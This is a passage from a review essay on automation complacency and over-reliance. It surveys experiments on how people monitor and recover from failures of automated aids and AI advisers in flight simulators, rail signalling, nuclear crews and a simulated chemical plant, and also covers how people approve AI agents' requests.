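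After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The participants could therefore recognise a failure, but they missed failures when steering and fuel management also needed their attention. This is the strongest support for the attentional account.

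The constant condition included people whose automated routine always performed poorly, so a good record may not fully explain complacency. Predictable performance, even if mediocre, also seems to lead people to watch the automation less. This is awkward for plant managers, who want their software to perform consistently.

The experiment shows how quickly monitoring can decline, but not how far it would decline in a control room, where failures are much rarer. The single-task result offers limited reassurance, because watching one display for half an hour is much easier than watching it through a night shift.

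### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did simulated flying with a computer aid to people who did the same flying without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail an experiment with the same design and sample size. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

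Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
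|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

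Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. The published paper's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which was true of the events on which the aid failed. The trade press likewise treated the study as a warning about automated cockpits, as in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

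The students with the aid did better overall because every event counted the same. If a mistake made when the aid failed had counted more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the students without the aid would have done better. This aid failed on 12% of events, far more often than a plant would accept. If it had failed once in 1,000 events and the students had behaved the same way, the threshold would have been about 250 times. A $2 million explosion is 2,000 times as costly as a $1,000 slip, so even that aid could do more harm than good.

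The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who followed more wrong instructions tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and that they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to it (both correlations were about 0.6). Skitka collected the answers after the flights, so some students may have been explaining their behaviour rather than describing what caused it.

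Trusting the machine is therefore only part of the first step towards complacency. An operator can doubt the software and still assume that checking is the software's job. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, similarly treat a person's general tendency towards complacency as related to trust but distinct from it. A survey that asks operators whether they trust a system could miss their complacency.

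### Experience, instructions and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it. This fits the attentional account, since people who practice with a reliable system mostly see it being right. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from missing events or following bad advice when an aid is imperfect.

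In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students used a similar aid, either alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check its instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also heard an explanation of the two kinds of error people make with such aids. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

Neither the order to check nor the word on the screen had a significant effect. The explanation reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but the students missed just as many unannounced events. "Cannot be prevented" is therefore fair only in the sense that training does not eliminate these errors, since it can reduce some of them.

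The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. If two people each caught 35% of errors independently, together they would catch 58%. Before the experiment, Skitka suggested that pairs might fall short of this because people often put in less effort when they share a task. She cited earlier work in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

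This result suggests that procedures like the double sign-off on the acetone step at Cork may add little protection, since each person may assume that the other has looked. But the second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A colleague who had no other task and had to read the tank level independently might add more.

### How often an operator should check

The psychologist Neville Moray and Inagaki object that researchers often call people complacent without showing that they should have checked more. If a system rarely fails, the best strategy is to check it rarely. Someone who follows that strategy will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

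Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a check takes three minutes. An operator who checks everything spends 50 hours for each error encountered, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. If the operator recognises 60% of those errors, each one caught takes about 83 hours and costs $8,300. Checking is worth the money if a typical error costs the plant $2 million, but not if it costs $1,000.

A similar calculation gives the best interval between checks on a continuous process. Let *k* be the cost of a check, *λ* the number of faults an hour, *h* the loss for each hour a fault goes unseen, and *T* the hours between checks. A fault goes unseen for T/2 hours on average, so

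cost per hour = k/T + λ·h·T/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2k / (λ·h)).

Suppose each check costs $5, the software fails once every 1,000 hours, and an undetected fault loses $400 an hour. The operator should check every five hours. If the software improves to one failure every 4,000 hours, the best interval doubles to ten hours. An operator who then checks half as often has adjusted correctly, although each fault will go unnoticed for longer. An experimenter who measured only the time taken to notice a fault would record a decline in performance.

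*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to a simulated flight in which one task is automated. It compares each participant's pattern of checks with the best possible pattern. In that simulation, the best pattern was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

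The objection weakens the explanation more than the finding. People with steady, reliable automation did monitor poorly, but some of them may still have been learning where to look. That is a less plausible explanation for the students with Skitka's aid, who needed only to glance at a gauge. Students without the aid handled nearly all of the same events and steered just as well.

### When sensible neglect is wrong for the plant

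An operator's estimate of the value of checking can fit their own experience and still be wrong for the plant, because the most costly errors may be too rare for any one person to encounter. Suppose software recommends a setting every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. Of every 100 wrong recommendations, 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $2 million. Checking every recommendation would take nearly five hours a day.

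The average wrong recommendation costs about $21,000, so an operator who catches 60% of them saves the plant about $12,600 for every $5,000 spent on checking. But with five crews sharing the work, each crew would receive the $2 million error about once in 14 years. An operator who has met only ordinary errors sees a saving of $600 for the same $5,000, and on that evidence it makes sense to stop checking.

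Operators can become complacent even when they work next to the reactor and could be hurt themselves, so selfishness isn't needed to explain complacency. Incentives can make it worse, because checking takes time from the operator's shift and managers can see any delay, but nobody records the accidents that checks prevent.

Irreversibility also changes how often the operator should check. The formula for the best interval assumes that the loss grows steadily while a fault goes unseen. Suppose instead that a fault does no harm for half an hour and then destroys a $2 million reactor. An operator who checks every five hours will catch one fault in ten. If a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours, the missed ones cost an average of $1,800 an hour. Checking every half hour would cost $10 an hour and, if the checks never failed, catch every fault.

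Half-hourly checks would pay for themselves even if the fault occurred only once in about 23 years. But at that rate, operators would make roughly 400,000 checks for each fault found, and nothing in the experiments suggests that anyone could do them all carefully. When a check is worth its cost but a person can't sustain it, the plant needs an independent automatic safeguard or a design in which the fault takes longer to become irreversible.

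Aerossurance describes how a few uneventful outcomes can mislead people even without automation. In May 2015, a team of railway workers near Doncaster walked back from a job while trains were running, without incident. After lunch they assumed they could do the same again, and had a near miss. The first walk had been safe, but it was very little evidence of how dangerous the next one would be.

### Approving what an AI proposes

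Researchers who study language models usually use the term over-reliance, which means following or trusting automation where it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from the feeling of trust. People may accept an answer they doubt because it saves time or because checking it would take more effort than they can spare.

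Language models add other causes of complacency. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models write fluently and often confidently whether or not they are right, and that they tend to agree with the user. An operator may notice that the needle on a stuck gauge has stopped moving, but a wrong explanation of the probe readings can read just as well as a correct one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. The number of incidents in which people relied on AI without adequately checking it rose as AI spread, and these incidents made up a sustained share of all those reported over the past decade. That is consistent with more people using AI and no improvement in how they check it. But reported incidents are not a random sample, and calculating how often people catch AI errors would also require the number of errors they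 caught.

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, often ask the user to approve a step before they take it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, repeated many times a day. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day, each takes three minutes to check properly, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Checking them all properly takes three hours a day, and a harmful request arrives about once every 17 working days. Clicking "approve" takes a second and is nearly always right, so it can easily become a habit.

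A log of approvals would barely reveal whether operators read the requests they approve. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect checker approves 999 and someone who never reads them approves all 1,000. A very high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of complacency, and the log is equally weak evidence of oversight. It would be more informative to measure how long operators spend reading requests and how they respond to a harmful request that the company inserts as a test.

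The number of requests matters as well as how people respond to them. If 55 of the 60 daily requests are for steps that the user could easily undo, the agent could take those without asking. The other five would need only 15 minutes of checking a day. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people's reliance on an agent changes when designers add friction or have users delegate only selected steps of its work.

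### The feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. It may weaken when a person approves a machine's choice, even though they still press the button. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Zanatto and colleagues that separated the decisions of what to do, whether to do it, and when. People felt less in control when the machine chose the action or decided whether to act, but not when it only set the timing. An operator who chooses when to start a feed, but always starts the one the software names, could therefore feel little control over the result.

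In Chen and Zhang's first experiment, people took fewer risks when they had to stop an automatic process than when they carried out each step themselves. Fifty-five students inflated balloons on a screen, earning a little more with each pump but losing the money if the balloon burst. In half the trials they pressed a key for every pump. In the others the computer kept pumping about three times a second until they stopped it. Among balloons that didn't burst, students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the automatic pump.

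Participants may have stopped earlier to allow for their own reaction time. In the later experiments, people felt less agency and took fewer risks when the level of automation was higher, but felt more agency and took more risks when the automation was more reliable. The reliability result fits the idea that a good record makes people less cautious. However, Chen and Zhang also cite a 2023 study by Vantrepotte and colleagues in which people felt more in control with a less reliable system, perhaps because they had to stay more involved.

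The connection with complacency is still uncertain. The students saw each balloon's result within seconds and had to decide when to stop every one. An operator who has approved correct advice for a year gets no such reminder that the decision is theirs.

### Failures that look like complacency

An operator who starts the DECC feed when the acetone is missing may be complacent. They may instead have looked at the probes but forgotten how to interpret them, been dealing with another vessel, or seen the problem but felt unable to overrule the software. An accident report could describe all of these as a failure to monitor, although each needs a different remedy.

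The loss of skill that Bainbridge described can make complacency worse, since someone who can't interpret the readings has less reason to look at them. But the 1993 experiment suggests that even a skilled operator can become complacent within half an hour. Someone without the skill may still watch the readings attentively but not understand them. A plant can distinguish complacency from loss of skill by giving operators a simulated fault and no other work. Operators who find the fault then, but miss it when they are busy, still have the skill.

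Too little work can also cause operators to miss failures. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, and that this explains why people perform badly when they have too little to do. If they are right, an operator on a quiet night could miss a fault despite trying to watch. Taking away other tasks, which helped in the 1993 experiment, might make monitoring worse over a 12-hour shift.

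The word "complacency" can also make a design problem look like a personal failing. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, examine the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose officers did not realise that the ship had drifted off its track. They criticise investigators for blaming the crew's motivation when research shows that tools and tasks shape what people notice. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that the term "over-reliance" encourages companies to respond with training or new procedures that leave some of the causes unaddressed.

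A company may also hold operators responsible for the outcome without giving them the practical authority to change it. The ENEOS operators who phoned a manager about stopping the AI were already paying attention, so telling them to watch more closely would not have helped.

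## Whether more automation makes failures harder to recover from

Operators who notice that the software has failed still have to run the process without it. Many psychologists expect that giving the software more of the work improves routine performance and lightens the operator's workload, but makes performance fall further when the software fails. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They expect the largest fall once the software selects the action as well as analysing the situation.

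If they are right, the choice between a copilot and an autopilot depends on how often the software fails and how much worse the recovery becomes. Suppose that automating another stage of the work saves $200 a batch but adds $500,000 to the average loss when the software fails. The change saves money overall only if the software fails less than about once in 2,500 batches. If the added loss is $5 million, the limit is about once in 25,000. A plant therefore needs to know how much automation worsens recovery, as well as whether it does.

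### Eighteen experiments combined

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published the main synthesis of the evidence in 2014. They found 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each study, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results in those conditions, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

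| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the direction of each effect but not its size. Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers gave two conditions different ranks only if they differed significantly. If results were better in the most automated of three conditions, and the other two ranked equally, the study scored +0.82 whether the gain was one second or ten minutes. A study too small to detect a real effect scored zero.

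The evidence that more automation worsens recovery and situation awareness is also weaker than the evidence that it improves routine performance. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values to about 0.06 for recovery and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for routine performance would still be well below it.

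The definition of recovery matters even more when the concern is bad advice. The measure covered only complete breakdowns, in which the automation stopped and people had to do its task by hand. The researchers counted following wrong advice as poor situation awareness. The −0.34 therefore applies only when the software stops working, and it doesn't show whether people catch a smaller share of wrong advice as automation increases.

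### The step from analysis to recommendation

Six of the studies compared automation that analysed the situation with automation that also selected an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. The researchers reasoned that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the process, which helps them when they have to take over. They advised designers concerned about recovery to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also rejected the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

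On this account, many copilots carry much of the risk usually associated with autopilots. Software that recommends starting the DECC feed has already selected the action, even though an operator opens the valve, whereas software that only reports that no acetone has flowed and the probes still disagree leaves the choice to the operator. If the finding is right, limiting software to diagnosis does more to keep operators able to take over than having them carry out its recommendations.

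But the −0.90 comes from only two of the six studies, because the others didn't measure recovery from a breakdown. The two correlations were −0.82 and −1. Both studies used students, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. The result is a good reason to investigate the step from analysis to recommendation, but it is not enough evidence to support a general design rule.

The meta-analysis contains even less evidence about experts. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. One of the four found better routine performance with more automation, two found no difference, and one found worse performance. None found a significant loss of situation awareness. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured recovery, and it found no significant effect.

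Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that little evidence supports it in complex work. But one of the four studies had six participants, and another had three in each condition. Studies that small would miss most effects, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

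Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. They reanalysed an experiment that the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, had run in 2002 for a different purpose. Eight crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. Each crew worked by hand in one condition and used a computerised procedure system at one of three levels of automation in each of the others. In each scenario a valve in the relief system failed to close, and the crew had to find the fault and deal with it.

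Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the stuck valve changed measurably. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that the differences in awareness between the four conditions were only just significant (p = 0.05), although the upward trend across them was large. The operators' own ratings did agree with the lumberjack effect, because they reported more difficulties from being out of the loop when the automation did more.

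The talk also describes an earlier experiment at the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance when something failed. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system.

In a third Halden experiment, in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when systems failed. Researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of what the plant was doing and identified 17 probable cases. Further analysis did not show the decline in performance they had expected. The experiment was designed around other questions, so the analysis did not compare degrees of automation.

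Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### The objection that the wrong thing failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant, not the automation. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working. More help from working software could well make a fault easier to manage. To test the hypothesis, the experimenters would have needed to switch off the procedure system during a task, or make it recommend a wrong step or miss a critical state.

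Cork illustrates the distinction. If software correctly reports that no acetone has flowed, more automation may help the operators avoid the explosion. If it wrongly reports that the acetone is in the vessel, the same degree of automation may make them less likely to look at the probes. The simulator study is evidence about the first case, and the lumberjack effect concerns the second.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' answers about how important various readings were for the state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also answered after the scenario ended, by which time they might have worked out what had happened, so their answers may not show what they knew while the fault was developing.

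The experiment did not measure routine performance, so half of the predicted trade-off went untested. It also had only eight crews. With that sample, a comparison of two conditions has about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium. The effect would have to be more than twice as large to give an 80% chance of detection. Because a valve stuck in every scenario, crews probably expected a fault by the second scenario.

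The objection that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the operators' ratings is less convincing. The operators did report the drawback that the hypothesis predicts, but people often misjudge how a system affects them. For example, the students thought alarm predictions were helpful, although their diagnoses were no more accurate.

Together the objections show that the study was not a fair test of the lumberjack effect, but they aren't evidence that licensed crews suffer from it. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether they do is still an open question, but other writers often treat it as settled. For example, Johnson (2025), a paper on industrial systems, cites the 2014 meta-analysis as showing "clear trade-offs".

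### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They use three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. Experiments that count only a sudden loss of function will miss many of the failures that cause accidents. But if every unwelcome surprise counts as a failure, almost any bad outcome can be made to fit the hypothesis, and no experiment could refute it.

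Their classification separates simple breakdowns, such as a program error or a loss of power, from systemic failures, in which the automation may do exactly what its designers intended. It may be operating outside the conditions it was designed for, or hiding damage by compensating for a broken component. Another category covers poor interaction, such as a mode that the operator can't see.

Systemic failures are especially relevant to process plants because the operator gets no signal to take over. If a controller masks a slow fault, as Bainbridge described, the operator has to detect the failure and work out its cause before recovering in whatever time is left. With a blank screen, the operator knows at once that the software has failed and only has to recover.

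Experiments rarely include systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) classified 93 failure events from studies of automated driving and found only two studies that used them. Most simulated hidden or unexpected modes, and many used similar scenarios in which the driver had to take over.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. In a 1998 Halden study, process experts classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by counting how often controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, and for how long. Different formulas gave different answers, and the two researchers could justify almost any classification. Several airlines have had a similar difficulty. According to a U.S. aviation working group, they began with policies that ranked cockpit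 automation in fixed levels, then abandoned them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions independently.

This criticism applies more to general claims about "more automation" than to particular design choices. It may be unclear whether a plant is at level 4 or level 6 overall, but its operators can still compare software that recommends a feed rate with software that sets it.

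### Pilots and the final weapon release

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared two automated conditions that differed only in who carried out an irreversible action. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to follow a path, watch a set of lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found the target, selected a weapon and fired it. In the other, the computer did everything up to firing, and the pilot decided whether to fire. The pilots also did all the tasks by hand in separate trials.

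Pilots responded faster to a faulty light or gauge when they kept the final release than when the computer fired (3.28 seconds compared with 3.81), but they followed the flight path less accurately. Both differences were only just statistically significant. Hancock suggests that when the computer could fire at any moment, pilots watched the targets and flight path in the middle of the screen and neglected the gauges at the edge. Full automation removed a task but left pilots responsible for what the computer did, so they still had to watch it.

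In each automated trial, the computer selected the wrong weapon for the last target. Under full automation, pilots recognised the mistake all but once, but only after the weapon had gone, when they could no longer stop it. They were also unusually well prepared, because Hancock had told them they would have to report how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and each trial lasted only six minutes.

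Hancock concludes that people should keep direct control of the most critical parts of a task. That may be sound advice, but a half-second advantage on a different task is weak evidence for it, particularly since the pilots flew worse. They handled nearly all the targets correctly with or without help, so the experiment couldn't show whether keeping control of the final release made them better at stopping a wrong release.

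### Signallers and a closed platform

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested automation that operators already used in their jobs. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, controlled simulated trains in three ways: setting every route by hand, using a system that sent trains along fixed paths, and supervising Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to choose routes and decide which train goes first. Halfway through each 30-minute session, a researcher announced that a platform had closed, and the signallers had to route trains around it.

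| | By hand | Fixed paths | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Standard deviation between signallers, in points | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Automatic route setting (ARS) gave the lowest workload and the most consistent performance. Its average score was significantly better than that of manual control but not significantly better than that of fixed paths, and two of the six signallers did better with fixed paths. After the closure, workload rose by 1.9 points with ARS and by about 1.1 in the other two conditions. The larger rise is a mild form of the trade-off, since signallers using ARS had more catching up to do, but they still reported less workload after the closure than in either of the other conditions.

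The study, which used experts and real automation, supports the first half of the lumberjack hypothesis but provides much less evidence about the second half. The simulator gave one performance score for the whole session, so Balfe and colleagues couldn't compare performance before and after the closure. They also couldn't measure how often ARS made a wrong decision during the disruption. Someone had also told the signallers exactly what had changed and when.

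The signallers' behaviour suggests that experts may avoid failures by learning the software's weaknesses and restricting it before it makes a mistake. Signallers can place an electronic reminder on a section of track to stop trains being sent there. They used these reminders far more with ARS than in the other conditions, to prevent it from choosing routes they didn't want. With ARS they also spent more than a third of the time leaning back and watching, compared with about 2% when they set the routes by hand.

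A poor routing decision in this experiment also caused only delay, because a separate interlocking system prevented signallers and software from setting conflicting routes in all three conditions. This resembles a plant whose AI adjusts production while an independent safety system protects the reactor, and high automation looks attractive in such a plant. The result can't be extended to decisions that the safety system doesn't cover.

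### Novices, experts and the kind of failure

Expertise could explain part of the disagreement. In most laboratory experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Real automation usually fails in particular circumstances, which experienced operators such as the signallers learn to recognise. Their experience helps only with familiar failures, however. When software replaces a correct reading with a wrong one for the first time, novices and experts may both trust the software.

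The studies of experts also had more realistic tasks and fewer participants than the student experiments, and in the nuclear and rail studies the failures were in the plant or the railway while the automation kept working. Because these differences occur together, nobody can tell from the studies which one matters. The kind of failure seems the most important, because the two sides made opposite predictions about different events. More automation could help a crew manage a stuck valve and also make the same crew worse at noticing a wrong instruction.

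Competing tasks may matter too. The 2014 meta-analysis found no difference between experiments with one task and those with several, but it had few studies to compare. The effect is clearer in driving research. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that drivers who did other things while the automation was on had poorer situation awareness than drivers in manual control. A highly automated car gives drivers more opportunity to do other things. A newer synthesis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), starts from mixed earlier findings on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

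A direct test would give licensed crews a procedure system that occasionally recommends a wrong step, and compare how often they catch it at different degrees of automation. It would require many crews, because a crew that has met one wrong step will look for the next and can't be surprised again. If crews caught 60% of wrong steps at a low degree of automation and 40% at a high one, the experimenters would need nearly 100 crews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the Halden experiment had eight in total.

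## Experiments with advisory systems in simulated control rooms

Licensed crews are scarce, so researchers usually test advisory software on students. At the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with an AI adviser. The experiment is good evidence about how correct advice changes people's speed and attention, but weak evidence about whether they would notice wrong advice, which experiments with a simulated spacecraft tested more directly.

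### The plant and its faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used a simulated plant that reacts methanol with air to make 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour. The plant has 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms that need no response. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest included doctoral students and a few professors. After less than an hour of training, each participant dealt with three faults, always in the same order, and spent 15 to 18 minutes on each.

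The participants formed four groups of 23:

- The plain-alarm group had procedures on paper, and all its alarms appeared in white.
- The paper group had the same procedures, but its alarms appeared in red, orange or yellow according to priority.
- The screen group had coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus the adviser.

In Scenario 1, a pump draws methanol out of a storage tank while nitrogen flows in to fill the space. The automatic pressure control fails, too little nitrogen enters, and the pressure falls. The operator has to switch to manual control and set a higher nitrogen flow. If the pressure falls too far, air gets into the tank, then the plant shuts down, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

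The gas law gives a rough estimate of the time available. Suppose 15 m³ of nitrogen sits above the methanol at 101,900 pascals, and the pump removes 4 m³ of methanol an hour while no nitrogen enters. As the nitrogen expands to fill the growing space, its pressure falls to 96,800 pascals in about 12 minutes. Below that pressure, the adviser's model treats the loss of the tank as certain.

In scenario 2 the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. In scenario 3 the cooling in the heat-recovery section fails and sets off a flood of alarms. Nobody can repair this from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment. The operator also has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18 minutes are up.

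### How the adviser arrives at a set point

The adviser in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is built around an influence diagram, a network that links the plant's variables by probabilities and includes the operator's possible decisions and the cost of each outcome. The engineers based most of the probabilities on the physical equations of the process.

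The adviser detects a fault by looking for readings that don't belong together. It calculates

conflict = log [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) ÷ P(both readings together)].

A positive conflict value means the combination is rarer than if the readings were unrelated. In scenario 1, the controller is on automatic, which normally keeps the nitrogen flow just under 4 m³/h, but the flow is low. Suppose the controller is on automatic 95% of the time, the flow is low 4% of the time, and the two coincide 0.1% of the time. The conflict is then log(0.038 ÷ 0.001), or about 3.6 in natural logarithms.

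The adviser next tests whether a fault would explain the contradiction. Suppose the control valve is faulty 0.1% of the time, and when it is faulty, the controller is on automatic with a low flow 90% of the time. Adding the fault to the readings changes the conflict to about −3.2. Because the value is now negative, the adviser reports a control valve failure.

The diagram predicts the pressure for each of the next ten minutes under each available decision, then picks the decision with the highest expected utility, as in Horvitz's scheme. A tank explosion, for example, counts as a loss of about $1 million. In scenario 1, the best decision is to switch to manual and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. The diagram gives a range because it divides every quantity into intervals, and finer intervals would make it too slow.

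A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning to keep the process close to its target, then proposes an exact value of 5.6 m³/h. The adviser displays this value only if it lies inside the diagram's range. Otherwise, the operator sees only the range.

This check limits the harm that an erratic learning program can do, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis. If the diagram identifies the wrong fault, it will also calculate the wrong range, and a number inside that range will pass. Scenario 2 contains a mild example. A low nitrogen flow looks the same whether the control valve or the nitrogen supply has failed, and the adviser first diagnoses a valve failure. It checks again after ten seconds, finds that the contradiction remains, and changes its diagnosis to a supply failure. This mistake does little harm because the operator can easily undo a change to a nitrogen setting. If an adviser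 wrongly recommended starting the DECC feed at Cork, there might be no chance to correct the error.

### Faster reactions

The clearest test of the adviser compares the screen group with the AI group, because only the advice differed between them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues call these groups 1 and 2. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) calls them groups 3 and 4 and adds results on errors and consequences. Both papers compare the performance of 21 people in each group.

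| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reaction time without advice | 276 s | 267 s | 190 s |
| Mean reaction time with advice | 107 s | 63 s | 117 s |
| Difference in reaction time | Significant | Significant | Not significant |
| Difference in error rate | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Difference in consequences | Not significant | Better with advice | Not significant |

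Reaction time was measured from the start of the fault until the participant switched the affected control between automatic and manual. On average, it fell by almost three minutes in scenario 1 and by more than three in scenario 2. Individual times varied widely. In scenario 1, the AI group's standard deviation was 131 seconds, larger than its mean, so some people must have reacted almost at once while others took several minutes.

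Part of the gain probably came from earlier notice. The adviser can detect that the nitrogen flow is wrong before the pressure has fallen far enough to set off an alarm. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) mention that the researchers could ask the AI group their first question about the fault as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many other participants. No group received the early warning without the recommendation, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing sooner from the benefit of being told what to do.

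### Errors and consequences

Faster reactions did not measurably reduce errors. The AI group's error rate did not differ significantly from the screen group's in any scenario. In the two tank scenarios, an error meant failing to bring the pressure back under control before a shutdown. In scenario 3, it meant that the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models to predict who would make an error, and reaction time was not a useful predictor in either.

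Responding faster prevents an error only if the slower person would have missed the deadline. In the invented tank above, which fails after 12 minutes, someone who responds after 276 seconds still has more than seven minutes left. Someone who responds two or three minutes sooner has a useful extra margin, but both people save the tank. In a runaway reaction, those two or three minutes could determine whether a person acts in time.

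The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large change in errors. Almost everyone succeeded in scenario 1, which left little for the adviser to improve. According to one of the models, the success rate without advice in scenario 2 was about 86%, or 18 people out of 21. Even if all 21 people with advice had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. In scenario 3 the success rate without advice was 36%, according to the same model, and the adviser would have had to raise it to about 77% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

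The outcomes are the best evidence that the advice protected the plant. The researchers ranked them from safe, through air in the tank and a shutdown, to an implosion or an overheated reactor. In scenario 2, the AI group had significantly better outcomes (p = 0.004). The advice may have helped because the right response had several steps, which participants would otherwise have had to find in a longer procedure while the pressure fell.

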